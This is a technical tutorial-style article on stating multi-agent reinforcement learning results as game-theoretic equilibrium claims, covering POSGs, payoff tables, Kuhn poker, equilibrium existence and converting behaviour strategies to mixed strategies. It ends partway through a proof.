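# From joint policies to strategy profiles: stating multi-agent reinforcement learning results as game-theoretic equilibrium claims

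## The objects on each side: games, policies and strategy profiles

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent collects numerical rewards, which usually depend on what the other agents do. Game theory studies the same kind of situation mathematically and, in its basic form, without any learning. Players make choices that determine their payoffs, and the theorist asks which combinations of choices are stable, meaning that no player would do better by changing only its own choice.

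Multi-agent reinforcement learning and game theory often use different words for the same objects. A training run ends with a *joint policy*, usually one decision rule per agent. Game theorists speak of a *strategy profile*, one strategy per player, and call it an *equilibrium* when it is stable. To claim that their agents have reached an equilibrium, researchers have to translate from the first vocabulary into the second. For a one-shot game this is close to a change of words, but when agents act many times and see only part of their environment, the same equilibrium claim can be true under one reading of the terms and false under another.

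### One-shot games

A *normal-form game* consists of a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a reward function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. All players choose at the same moment, each collects its reward, and the game is over. With two players the whole game fits in a table. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player cooperates (C) or defects (D). These are the payoffs from Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer's textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with the row player's number first:

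| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| D | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

A *strategy* assigns a probability to each of a player's actions. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action, while a mixed strategy spreads it over several. If each player chooses an action by tossing a fair coin, each cell has probability 1/4 and each player's expected payoff is (−1 − 5 + 0 − 3)/4 = −2.25.

A *unilateral deviation* is a change in one player's strategy while the other's stays the same. A player's *deviation gain* is the most it can add to its expected payoff in this way. At (C, C), switching to D raises a player's payoff from −1 to 0, a gain of 1. If both players toss a coin, each expects −2.25, and switching to D raises a player's expected payoff to −1.5, a gain of 0.75. If the row player cooperates with probability p and the column player with probability q, the row player's gain from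 switching to D is p(2 − q). Since q is at most 1, this gain is zero only when p is zero. By symmetry, the column player's gain is zero only when q is zero.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile in which every deviation gain is zero. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one, (D, D), where both players do worse than at (C, C), so an equilibrium is stable but not necessarily a good outcome. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite normal-form game has at least one equilibrium, though possibly only in mixed strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random.

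An *epsilon-Nash equilibrium* relaxes the condition by requiring only that every deviation gain be at most some number ε. So (C, C) is an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε of 1 or more. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, works the same example with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, where the threshold is 2 even though the strategic situation is the same. Because ε is in units of reward, it means very little without the reward scale.

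### Games that last, with hidden states

Most reinforcement learning environments run for many steps, and agents rarely observe the full state. The standard model for this is the *partially observable stochastic game* (POSG), usually cited to Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein's 2004 paper *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*. Their algorithm prunes dominated strategies, as one would in a normal-form game, but without writing out the payoff table. Many papers call the same model a partially observable Markov game. Both names come from the fully observed case, where "stochastic game" (Lloyd Shapley's 1953 model) and "Markov game" mean the same thing, as UoE Agents' *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* points out.

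In the compact form that Becker and Sunberg (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods*, use, a POSG with a finite horizon is a tuple $(N, S, A, O, T, Z, r, D, \gamma, b_0)$:

- $N$ is the set of agents and $S$ the set of states of the environment.
- $A_i$ holds the actions of agent $i$, and $O_i$ its possible observations.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the state moves from $s$ to $s'$ when the agents take the joint action $a$, which is one action from each.
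- $Z_i$ gives the probability of each observation that agent $i$ may receive after that move.
- $r_i(s, a)$ is agent $i$'s own reward.
- $D$ is the number of steps, $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, and $b_0$ the distribution of the first state.

An *episode* is one play of the game. The environment draws an initial state. At each step until the game ends, each agent receives a private observation, all agents act simultaneously, the agents receive rewards, and the environment moves to the next state. An agent's *action-observation history* consists of every observation it has received, up to and including the current one, and the actions it took in between.

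Albrecht and colleagues instead define the history as the sequence of observations alone, so the observation function determines whether it includes an agent's own past actions. The difference matters because an agent that randomises and does not record which action it drew loses information that later observations may not restore.

A *policy* $\pi_i$ maps a history to probabilities over actions. A *joint policy* $\pi = (\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n)$ has one for each agent, and $\pi_{-i}$ is shorthand for everyone's policy except agent $i$'s. The *expected return* of agent $i$ is its average discounted sum of rewards when all agents follow $\pi$:

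$$U_i(\pi) = \sum_{\hat h} \Pr(\hat h \mid \pi)\, u_i(\hat h), \qquad u_i(\hat h) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t).$$

The first sum runs over full histories $\hat h$, which contain every state, observation and action in an episode and which no single agent sees. The probability of a full history is the probability of the first state multiplied, at each step, by the probabilities of the observations, the actions under $\pi$, and the next state. This product includes every agent's policy, so $U_i$ depends on the whole joint policy, not just on $\pi_i$.

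For this reason the common phrase that each agent "maximises its own return" is not yet a problem statement. UoE Agents make this complaint about many papers in the field: until somebody specifies the other policies, nobody can tell whether a given policy has met the goal. The Nash condition repairs it. A joint policy $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le U_i(\pi) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative policy } \pi_i',$$

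and an ε-Nash equilibrium if $U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le U_i(\pi) + \varepsilon$. Equivalently, each policy is a *best response*, one that maximises its agent's return against the fixed policies of the others. Game theorists usually assume that the players know the rules and each other's payoffs, while learning agents typically know neither. The condition is indifferent to this. It concerns the game and the joint policy, however the agents came by it.

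Garrido-Merchán gives a small numerical example. A victim is behind either the left or the right door, with equal probability. Each of two rescuers gets a private signal that indicates the correct door with probability 0.8, and then enters one door. Both receive 10 if they both enter the victim's door, −10 if they both enter the empty one, and −2 if they split up. The episode has a single step, so a rescuer's history is just their signal. If both follow their signals, they are both right with probability 0.64, both wrong with probability 0.04 and split with probability 0.32, so the expected return is 6.4 − 0.4 − 0.64 = 5.36.

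This joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if neither rescuer can raise the return by changing only its own rule. With two signals and two doors, each rescuer has four deterministic rules. Against a partner that follows its signal, following the signal returns 5.36, doing the opposite returns −1.36, and always entering the left door, or always the right one, returns 2. A randomised rule returns a weighted average of these four values, so it cannot exceed 5.36. Following the signal is therefore a best response for each rescuer, and the joint policy is an equilibrium.

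### The textbook dictionary

Albrecht and colleagues close their chapter on games with a short dictionary between the two fields.

| Reinforcement learning | Game theory |
|---|---|
| environment | game |
| agent | player |
| reward | payoff, utility |
| policy | strategy |
| deterministic X | pure X |
| probabilistic X | mixed X |
| joint X | X profile |

The last row shows a general pattern in which "joint" in reinforcement learning corresponds to "profile" in game theory. A joint reward is a payoff profile, and a deterministic joint policy is a pure strategy profile. A joint policy is likewise a strategy profile, and researchers use the two terms interchangeably. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) introduces π as the "joint strategy profile", while *NashDreamer* (2026), on two-player zero-sum games, defines a Nash equilibrium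 as a joint policy.

The dictionary is enough for the Prisoner's Dilemma. For a POSG it is correct but incomplete, and a researcher who relies on it alone can get an equilibrium claim wrong, because "policy" can refer to several different objects.

Papers differ in what a policy takes as input. In *NashDreamer*, a policy conditions on the player's entire action-observation history, with *perfect recall*, meaning that the player never forgets anything it has observed or done. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), the game is also a POSG, but a policy conditions only on the latest observation, although the method would also work for agents with memory. Albrecht and colleagues also allow a policy to condition on the most recent k observations. Game theory allows less freedom, because a strategy makes one choice per *information set*, a set of positions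 that the player cannot tell apart, and the game defines these sets. Garrido-Merchán concludes that choosing between a network with memory and one without is a choice of game, and that perfect recall is a property of the architecture.

Which policies a deviating agent may use is a separate choice, and it can determine whether a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that both rescuers always enter the left door, whatever their signals, for an average return of 0. If the only policies allowed ignore the signal, neither rescuer can improve, because switching to the right door splits the pair every time and returns −2. The joint policy is then a Nash equilibrium. If one rescuer may use its signal, however, following it against a partner who always goes left returns 2. The deviation gain is now 2, so the same joint policy in the same environment is no longer an equilibrium. *Independent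 Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) explicitly defines its ε-Nash condition over all policies of the full history. An equilibrium claim is incomplete unless it states the *policy class*, the set of policies that an agent or a deviator may use.

The dictionary pairs probabilistic policies with mixed strategies, which is right for one-shot games. Over a longer episode, however, a typical neural policy samples a new action at every step, which game theorists call a behaviour strategy. Under a mixed strategy in the strict sense, the agent randomly picks a complete deterministic plan before play starts. Suppose an agent goes left or right twice. If it tosses a coin before each move, each of the four possible sequences has probability 1/4. If it tosses once before the episode to choose between "left both times" and "right both times", only those two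 sequences can occur. In both cases, the agent goes left half the time at each step, taken alone. Whether the difference can matter depends on what the agent remembers.

Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*, define a policy as a function of the history and a random seed that the agent draws once per episode. This definition covers both cases, because the seed can supply independent noise for each step or noise that is correlated across steps.

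The word "joint" is also ambiguous about whether agents share a seed. If each agent has its own independent seed, Liu and colleagues call the result a *product policy*, and by their definition only a product policy can be a Nash equilibrium. If the agents share a seed, their actions can be correlated, and the result is still a joint policy but no longer a strategy profile in the ordinary sense. For example, if a shared coin sends players in the Prisoner's Dilemma to (C, D) or (D, C) with equal probability, each player cooperates half the time and has an expected payoff of −2.5. If each player flips a private coin instead, each still cooperates half the time, but the expected payoff is −2.25. Garrido-Merchán attributes the difference to whether the sampling code calls its random number generator once per agent or once for all agents.

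### Why a training curve is not enough

These distinctions matter because researchers can't tell from training results alone whether a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. It is one only if no agent could get a higher expected return by switching to any other policy while the others keep theirs, but a training curve plots only the returns of the policies the agents used.

Albrecht and colleagues warn that returns can settle without the joint policy converging to a solution of the game. Matching pennies is an example. One player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so at each of the four pure combinations the losing player would gain by switching. Agents that can represent only deterministic policies will cycle through these four combinations for as long as training lasts. Garrido-Merchán remarks that a flat learning curve in such a run is a sign of cycling,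 not convergence.

The same gap appears in larger experiments. *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (2025) trains two large teams, Blue and Red, against each other and reports the exploitability of each, which is roughly how much an opponent gains by training specifically against it. In a rock-paper-scissors variant, the exploitability figures were 0.002 and 0.004, and play matched the equilibrium that the researchers had derived by hand. In a battlefield game, exploitability was 4.7 for Blue and 26.1 for Red, against a reference return of about 76. The researchers do not claim an equilibrium there, and they suggest that the game may not have one to converge to. The training losses had settled in both games, so telling the two cases apart required a search over alternative policies.

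Getting from a joint policy to a defensible equilibrium claim takes several steps, roughly in this order:

1. Turn the partially observed environment into a payoff table, with each agent's deterministic plans as the rows and columns.
2. Convert each randomised policy into a mixed strategy, and back again, and check that the returns stay the same.
3. Find out what the policies forget, because a game among forgetful agents may have no equilibrium.
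4. Test unilateral deviations, being exact about what changes and what stays fixed.
5. Check whether the agents randomise independently, and if they don't, switch to an equilibrium concept for correlated play.
6. Where agents share a reward, ask which of several equilibria they have reached.
7. Look at the hidden states and the histories that play never reaches, where the Nash condition constrains very little.
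8. Measure how far the joint policy is from equilibrium, in units that mean something for the game.
9. State the claims that survive, together with the policy class and the ε that they depend on.

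## Turning a partially observed environment into a payoff table

The Prisoner's Dilemma is given as a payoff table, and one checks for an equilibrium by comparing payoffs along its rows and columns. A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) is instead given as a simulator or as a list of transition and observation probabilities. If the environment has finitely many states, actions and observations, and every episode ends after a fixed number of steps, a researcher can build a payoff table from it. Each row or column is a complete plan for an episode instead of a single action, and theorems about one-shot games apply to the table unchanged.

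The first step is to represent the environment as an *extensive-form game*, game theory's standard model of play over time. This is a tree in which each node is a position, each branch is a move by a player or by chance, and each leaf has one payoff per player.

### Unrolling the environment

1. Start at a root node and branch on everything that can happen in an episode: the first state, the noise in the observations, the agents' actions, the next state. Chance makes the random moves, with the POSG's own probabilities. Two episodes that reach the same state by different routes end at different nodes, so an environment with loops becomes a tree without any.
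2. Where agents act at the same moment, put their moves in some order, and let no agent observe another's move before it has made its own.
3. Group the nodes at which agent $i$ acts. Two of them belong to the same information set exactly when agent $i$ has the same action-observation history at both.
4. At each leaf, write every agent's discounted sum of rewards along the path from the root.
5. For each agent, list every deterministic mapping from its histories to actions. These plans are its pure strategies, and they label the rows or columns.
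6. Fill in the cells. With one plan fixed per agent, only chance is random, so each leaf that the plans can reach has a probability equal to the product of the chance probabilities on its path. The cell holds the average payoff over those leaves.

The rescuers from the previous section are a small example. This time they lose 10 for splitting up, the same as for entering the empty door together. Chance draws the victim's door and the two signals, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 nodes for the first rescuer. These fall into two information sets, because the rescuer knows only its own signal. Each node has two branches, so the second rescuer has 16 nodes, again in two information sets, and the tree ends in 32 leaves. Either rescuer can go first in the tree without changing the game.

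Hiding the earlier mover's choice is easy to get wrong in code. If the second rescuer's observation accidentally includes the door its partner picked, its two information sets become four, and it can copy that choice. Both rescuers then follow one signal and are right with probability 0.8, compared with 0.64 when they follow separate signals, which raises the expected return from 2.8 to 6. The same kind of leak can hurt an agent that faces an opponent. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that plans against an adversary called nature, which picks the transition probabilities from a set of candidates. In one example, the agent can secure 150 if nature has to choose without seeing the agent's action, but only 30 if nature sees it first.

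### What the tree keeps

Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, proved a theorem that justifies the step from environment to tree for *factored-observation stochastic games*. In these games, each observation has a private part and a public part. Every player receives the public part and knows that all the others receive it. A POSG is the special case in which the public part is always empty and every agent acts at every step. Conversely, merging the two parts gives a POSG in which each player has the same information and choices as before.

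Kovařík and colleagues show that unrolling a factored-observation game always gives a *timeable* extensive-form game with perfect recall, and that every such game is the unrolled form of some factored-observation game. A game is timeable if one can assign a time to every node so that each move takes at least one unit and all nodes in an information set have the same time. The unrolled game has perfect recall because an agent's history contains everything it has seen and done. Garrido-Merchán likewise writes that information sets under perfect recall and action-observation histories pick out the same classes of play.

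Most games outside the theorem are unusual. In a non-timeable game, one player might take any number of moves between two turns of an opponent who cannot tell how many there were. Other non-timeable games have information sets whose time order is circular. Kovařík and colleagues point out that no game against people in the real world can be like this. A software environment can be. Their construction gives every player an observation at every transition, even a blank one, so that each player can count the steps. A turn-based training environment that calls an agent only on its own turn may omit these observations, and step 3 then has to group the nodes by what the agent actually received.

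A classical extensive-form game records what a player knows only at the nodes where that player acts. Quite different environments can therefore produce the same tree, and it is impossible to recover from the tree which information was public. This is a serious problem for poker programs that break a game into pieces at public events, but it doesn't affect the Nash condition, which depends only on the available plans and their payoffs.

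A result about perfect-recall extensive-form games also applies to POSGs, as long as the agents' policies use their full histories. An agent with a short memory window merges information sets that would be distinct under perfect recall, and the resulting game may have no equilibrium.

### The rescuers' table

Each rescuer's plans are the four deterministic rules from the previous section: follow the signal (F), always go left (L), always go right (R), or invert the signal (I).

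Under the new payoffs only one event is good, namely that both rescuers enter the victim's door. If that has probability $P$, the expected return is $10P - 10(1 - P) = 20P - 10$, and the whole table reduces to finding $P$ for each pair of plans. The signals are independent once the victim's position is given:

- F with F: both signals must be right, so $P = 0.8^2 = 0.64$ and the return is 2.8.
- F with L: the victim must be on the left and the follower's signal must be right, so $P = 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and the return is −2.
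- F with I: one signal must be right and the other wrong, so $P = 0.16$ and the return is −6.8.
- L with L: $P = 0.5$, and the return is 0.
- L with R: the rescuers always split, so the return is −10.
- L with I: $P = 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, and the return is −8.
- I with I: both signals must be wrong, so $P = 0.04$ and the return is −9.2.

The combinations with R follow by swapping left and right.

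| | F | L | R | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2.8 | −2 | −2 | −6.8 |
| L | −2 | 0 | −10 | −8 |
| R | −2 | −10 | 0 | −8 |
| I | −6.8 | −8 | −8 | −9.2 |

One number per cell is enough because the rescuers share their reward. A unilateral deviation is now a move along a row or a column. Against a partner who follows its signal, for example, a rescuer chooses among 2.8, −2, −2 and −6.8. (FF, LL and RR are all equilibria, and choosing among them is a problem of its own.)

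Restricting the policy class leaves only some rows and columns of the table. Agents that cannot condition on the signal play the two-by-two game made of L and R, where the best return is 0. Randomised play needs no new cells, because its expected return is a weighted average of existing ones. If each rescuer independently tosses a fair coin to choose between F and L, the expected return is (2.8 − 2 − 2 + 0)/4 = −0.3.

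A researcher who has only a simulator can estimate a cell by running the two plans together many times and averaging the returns. Under FF, every episode returns 10 or −10, with a standard deviation of 9.6, so the average over 10,000 episodes has a standard error of about 0.1. That is precise enough here because the cells in a column mostly lie far apart, but it would not be in a game where the payoffs of good plans differ by hundredths.

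### How fast the table grows

Four plans per player is about as small as these tables get. Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game that Harold Kuhn devised in 1950, gives each player many more. The deck consists of one jack, one queen and one king. Each player antes 1 and receives one card. The first player checks or bets 1. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player checks or bets 1, and after that bet the first player folds or calls. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

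The first player may have to act at the start and again after a check followed by a bet. With three possible cards, that makes six information sets with two actions each, so the player has 2⁶ = 64 plans. The second player acts after either a check or a bet, and so also has six information sets and 64 plans. The table has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, although the tree has only 30 leaves (six deals, each with five possible betting sequences).

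Some of these plans are duplicates. A plan to bet with the king must still specify what to do with the king after a check and a bet, which can't happen under that plan. Removing the duplicates leaves the first player with 27 plans, while the second player keeps all 64.

The *sequence form*, which Kovařík and colleagues restate for factored-observation games, avoids the table. It stores one weight for each sequence of a player's own observations and actions, rather than a probability for each plan. Each weight is the product of that player's action probabilities along the sequence. In Kuhn poker this makes 13 variables per player, 12 for the combinations of information set and action and one for the empty sequence, whose weight is always 1. When the first player holds a jack, the weights of "bet" and "check" must sum to 1, and the weights of "check, then fold" and "check, then call" must sum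 to the weight of "check". The expected payoff is $x^\top A y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two players' lists of weights and $A$ is a 13-by-13 matrix with 30 nonzero entries.

Payoffs and constraints are linear in each player's own weights, so a linear program finds an equilibrium of any two-player zero-sum game in this form. In Kuhn poker, the first player loses 1/18 per hand on average at equilibrium. Schmid (2021) notes in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that optimal policies for such games can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game, but that with more players equilibria are harder to compute and guarantee less.

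The size of the game is a problem because the game tree grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, an agent with two possible observations and two actions at every step can have $2^{2t-1}$ different action-observation histories at step $t$.

| Steps | Histories | Deterministic plans | Plans without duplicates | Sequence-form variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 64 | 21 |
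| 3 | 42 | 4.4 × 10¹² | 16,384 | 85 |
| 4 | 170 | 1.5 × 10⁵¹ | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 341 |

The number of histories is exponential in the horizon and the number of plans is exponential in the number of histories, so the table grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. Removing duplicates makes the table much smaller, but it still grows at that rate. The sequence form and counterfactual regret minimisation each remove one of the two exponentials. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the algorithm behind many strong poker programs, adjusts the action probabilities separately at each information set and never lists a plan.

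Nobody writes the table down for anything larger than a toy problem. But equilibrium claims still refer to it, and using it is the shortest way to prove that an equilibrium exists.

### When an equilibrium must exist

With finitely many agents, states, actions and observations and a finite horizon, each agent has finitely many histories and therefore finitely many plans. The table is then a finite normal-form game, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, though the only equilibria may be mixed, as in Kuhn poker. If an agent has perfect recall, then by Kuhn's theorem each of its mixed strategies is equivalent to an ordinary policy that randomises at each step.

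This argument fails at its first step if episodes never end, because even an agent with two observations and two actions then has infinitely many histories and uncountably many plans. The result still holds with discounting, because rewards far in the future hardly count. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, write out the proof for a two-player zero-sum game in which an adversary falsifies what an agent observes. They need the zero-sum assumption to get equilibria of the finite-horizon games from von Neumann's minimax theorem. Nash's theorem gives such equilibria for any finite number of agents with separate rewards, and the rest of the proof still applies.

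Suppose that no reward exceeds $\bar R$ in size. Everything after step $N$ then contributes at most $\varepsilon_N = \bar R \gamma^N / (1 - \gamma)$ to anyone's return, whatever the policies. Cut the game off after $N$ steps, write $U_i^N$ for the return in this shorter game, and let $\pi^N$ be one of its equilibria, with arbitrary behaviour filled in after the cut. If agent $i$ deviates to any $\pi_i'$ in the endless game,

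$$U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}^N) \le U_i^N(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}^N) + \varepsilon_N \le U_i^N(\pi^N) + \varepsilon_N \le U_i(\pi^N) + 2\varepsilon_N.$$

The middle inequality is the Nash condition of the shorter game, and the outer two bound the effect of adding or removing the rewards after the first $N$ steps. So $\pi^N$ is a $2\varepsilon_N$-Nash equilibrium of the endless game. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, returns in the endless game range from −10 to 10, and no player can gain more than about 0.1 there by deviating alone from an equilibrium of the 50-step game. That may be accurate enough for many purposes.

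Obtaining an exact equilibrium requires taking a limit. A policy assigns a probability distribution over actions to each history. There are countably many histories, and each distribution lies in a closed and bounded set, so the sequence $\pi^1, \pi^2, \ldots$ has a subsequence whose action probabilities converge at every history. The limit of this subsequence is a joint policy $\pi^*$. The set of joint policies is called *compact* because every sequence in it has such a subsequence.

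The returns also converge, because the return over the first $N$ steps is a polynomial in finitely many action probabilities, hence continuous, and the tail is at most $\varepsilon_N$ for all policies at once. As $N$ grows along the subsequence, the inequality above becomes $U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}^*) \le U_i(\pi^*)$ in the limit, which is the Nash condition. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) contains the same argument for a different discounted game and a stricter concept, sequential equilibrium, which also constrains play at histories that are never reached.

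Finite action and observation sets keep the list of distributions countable and each distribution in a compact set. Perfect recall lets us turn the mixed equilibria of the shorter games into policies. Bounded rewards and $\gamma < 1$ make the tail of the return vanish. Without discounting, a sequence of good policies can converge to a bad one. Suppose that an agent can press a button once and earns 1 at every step from then on. Its long-run average reward is 1 whether it presses at step 10 or at step 10,000. As the pressing time goes to infinity, these policies converge at every history to never pressing, which earns 0. An existence proof for average rewards therefore needs a different argument. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) uses one even though its players see the state.

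An equilibrium is also defined for a particular initial-state distribution $b_0$, because $b_0$ enters the probability of every leaf. Kaplowitz and colleagues give a three-state example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, in which no policy is best against the adversary from every starting state. Always taking $a_1$ guarantees 100 from $s_2$ and $s_3$ but 0 from $s_1$, while tossing a coin at every step guarantees 50 from every state. To earn anything from $s_1$, the agent must at some point try $a_2$ after a run of reports of $s_1$. An adversary that starts in $s_3$ can fake that run, and taking $a_2$ there lowers the agent's reward. Training to an equilibrium from one set of initial states therefore doesn't establish an equilibrium from another.

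The proof also does not limit how much history $\pi^*$ uses. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* truncates memory instead of the horizon, so agents condition only on the last $\ell$ additions to their common and private information. Any equilibrium of the resulting finite game is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the original one, with ε shrinking as $\ell$ grows. This result requires some strong conditions, including that the influence of old information fades and that what the common information implies about the hidden state and the agents' private information does not depend on their strategies.

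### Robust POMDPs, where the question was open

Bovy and colleagues proved in 2024 that their games between an agent and nature have an equilibrium for any finite horizon, and they left the discounted infinite horizon as an open problem. This doesn't contradict the argument above, because even a one-step version of their games has a payoff table with infinitely many columns. Nature chooses numerical values for the unknown transition probabilities, usually from a continuum. For finite horizons, they handled this with the theory of convex games in which only one side has finitely many pure strategies.

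The problem is worse over an infinite horizon. Nature's histories include its own past choices, so there are uncountably many of them, and the argument can no longer pick a convergent subsequence history by history. Changing the definition of convergence for policies can sometimes recover compactness, as *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) does for zero-sum games on infinite spaces, but someone would have to check that this still works when players with memory act forever.

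*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) removes the obstacle for an important subclass, in which nature chooses separately for every state and action, may choose afresh at every step, and picks each time from a polytope, a set with flat sides and finitely many corners. Any point in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, so choosing a point is equivalent to choosing a corner at random with those weights, and nature needs only finitely many actions. The paper splits each step into the agent's move and then nature's, which gives an ordinary finite POSG in which corresponding strategies produce the same distribution of returns, up to a constant factor. A discount factor of $\beta^2$ in the original problem becomes $\beta$ in the game, because the game has twice as many steps.

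Latha and colleagues use this to compare values and computational difficulty, and they do not prove that equilibria exist. Their strategies condition on past observations but not on a player's own past actions, so perfect recall can fail. With those actions added to the histories, the finite game meets every assumption of the compactness argument and so has a discounted equilibrium. They also report that no algorithm can always decide whether the agent can guarantee an expected discounted return above a given threshold, even without an adversary, although algorithms can approximate the value to any precision.

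The class that Bovy and colleagues defined also includes games in which nature's choice in one state restricts its choice in another, and games in which a choice, once made, stays fixed for the rest of the episode. The reduction to corners does not cover these games, and the discounted case is still open for them.

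## Turning a randomised policy into a mixed strategy, and back

A trained network is almost never one of the deterministic plans that label a payoff table. It plays a behaviour strategy, which draws an action at random at each step. The table allows only mixed strategies, which draw a whole plan at random before the episode, so using the table requires converting the behaviour strategy into a mixed one.

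Several training methods end with a weighted collection of policies, from which the agent draws one per episode. This is a mixed strategy, and converting it back into a single policy by averaging the action probabilities is incorrect, although it is the obvious method.

### When two strategies are equivalent

Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, call two strategies of one player *realisation-equivalent* if they give the same probability distribution over the positions of the game, whatever fixed strategies the other players use. The two strategies therefore also give the same distribution over rewards and the same expected return for every player. Kuhn's theorem (1953) states that for a player with perfect recall, every mixed strategy is realisation-equivalent to some behaviour strategy, and vice versa.

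The definition mentions all possible opponents, which sounds impossible to check. It becomes easy once the probability of a full history is split up by who is responsible for each factor. If the agents randomise independently,

$$\Pr(\hat h \mid \pi) = c(\hat h) \prod_j x_j(\hat h), \qquad x_j(\hat h) = \prod_t \pi_j(a_j^t \mid h_j^t).$$

Here $c$ accounts for chance (the first state, the transitions and the observations), and $x_j$ is the product of agent $j$'s own action probabilities along the episode, which is the weight that the sequence form stores. Changing agent $j$'s strategy changes only $x_j$, so two strategies with the same weights are equivalent against any opponents. Heinrich and colleagues note that the converse also holds. In Kuhn poker, checking whether two strategies are equivalent therefore means comparing two lists of 13 numbers.

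### From a policy to a mixed strategy

Imagine that the agent tosses all its coins before the episode, one for every history that could possibly come up, and writes down the results. It has then drawn a deterministic plan, and the probability of drawing plan $s$ is

$$\sigma_i(s) = \prod_h \pi_i(s(h) \mid h),$$

with one factor for every history $h$ of agent $i$, including those that $s$ never reaches. During the episode the agent reads off the results as it needs them. Whether it tosses a coin early or late makes no difference to how the coin lands, so the two strategies are equivalent. Algebraically, if one adds up $\sigma_i(s)$ over all plans that agree with a given path, the factors for histories off the path sum to one, and only the product along the path remains.

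Suppose that each rescuer's network still explores a little, entering the door that its signal indicates with probability 0.9 and the other door with probability 0.1. The random choices for the two signals are independent, so the plan "follow the signal" (F) has probability 0.81, "always left" and "always right" have 0.09 each, and "invert the signal" has 0.01. With these weights for both rescuers, the average payoff over the sixteen cells of their table is 0.952. A direct calculation gives the same value. Each rescuer chooses the correct door with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, both do with probability 0.5476, and the expected payoff is 20 × 0.5476 − 10 = 0.952.

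The table also gives the deviation gain. Against such a partner the best plan is F, which returns 1.84, so each rescuer could gain 0.888 by switching to it. Two rescuers who always follow their signals are in exact equilibrium, but if exploration noise is left on during evaluation, they are only in a 0.888-Nash equilibrium.

Turning a randomised policy into a mixed strategy doesn't require perfect recall. Garrido-Merchán adds the only condition it needs, that the agent never meets the same information set twice in an episode. If it did, the policy would draw a new action at each visit, whereas a plan fixes a single action for that information set. Full histories satisfy the condition because they grow at every step and so never repeat, but a memoryless policy can easily violate it.

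### From a mixed strategy to a policy

Going back, the policy at history $h$ should choose action $a$ as often as the agent's plan does, given that the agent has got to $h$. Say that a plan *allows* $h$ if it picks, at every earlier point, the action that $h$ records. Then

$$\pi_i(a \mid h) = \frac{\text{total weight of the plans that allow } h \text{ and choose } a \text{ there}}{\text{total weight of the plans that allow } h}.$$

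If the denominator is zero, the agent never reaches $h$ under this mixed strategy, and any choice will do.

Multiplying the policy's probabilities along a path shows that it is equivalent to the mixed strategy. The plans that allow the next history are exactly those that allow $h$ and choose $a$ there, whatever observation follows. The numerator at each step therefore equals the denominator at the next, and these terms cancel. The product is the total weight of the plans that agree with the whole path, which is the mixed strategy's $x_i$. This cancellation depends on perfect recall. If $h$ did not record the agent's earlier actions, the denominator would combine plans that reach $h$ by different actions. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) uses the same ratio to extend the theorem to games in which players may not know about all the available moves.

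Several mixed strategies can lead to the same policy. A rescuer who draws F with probability 0.9 and "invert the signal" with probability 0.1 also enters the indicated door 90% of the time after either signal, and its return against every partner is the same as the exploring rescuer's. A policy in this game has two free numbers and a mixed strategy has three. In Kuhn poker, a policy has 6 and a mixed strategy has 63. The extra numbers describe how the agent's choice at one history is correlated with its choice at another that cannot occur in the same episode, which no opponent can observe.

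### Equilibria carry over, with the same epsilon

Take a POSG with finite sets and a finite horizon, in which the agents randomise independently and each policy may condition on the agent's full action-observation history. Let $\pi$ be a joint policy and $\sigma$ a mixed profile in which each $\sigma_i$ is realisation-equivalent to $\pi_i$. Then, for every $\varepsilon \ge 0$, $\pi$ is an ε-Nash equilibrium among policies if and only if $\sigma$ is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the payoff table.

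The proof has two steps.

1. Returns are the same. Replace $\pi_1$ by $\sigma_1$ and keep everybody else's policy. By equivalence, the distribution over full histories does not move, so no agent's return does. Replace $\pi_2$ by $\sigma_2$, and so on through all the agents. Hence $U_i(\pi) = U_i(\sigma)$ for every $i$.
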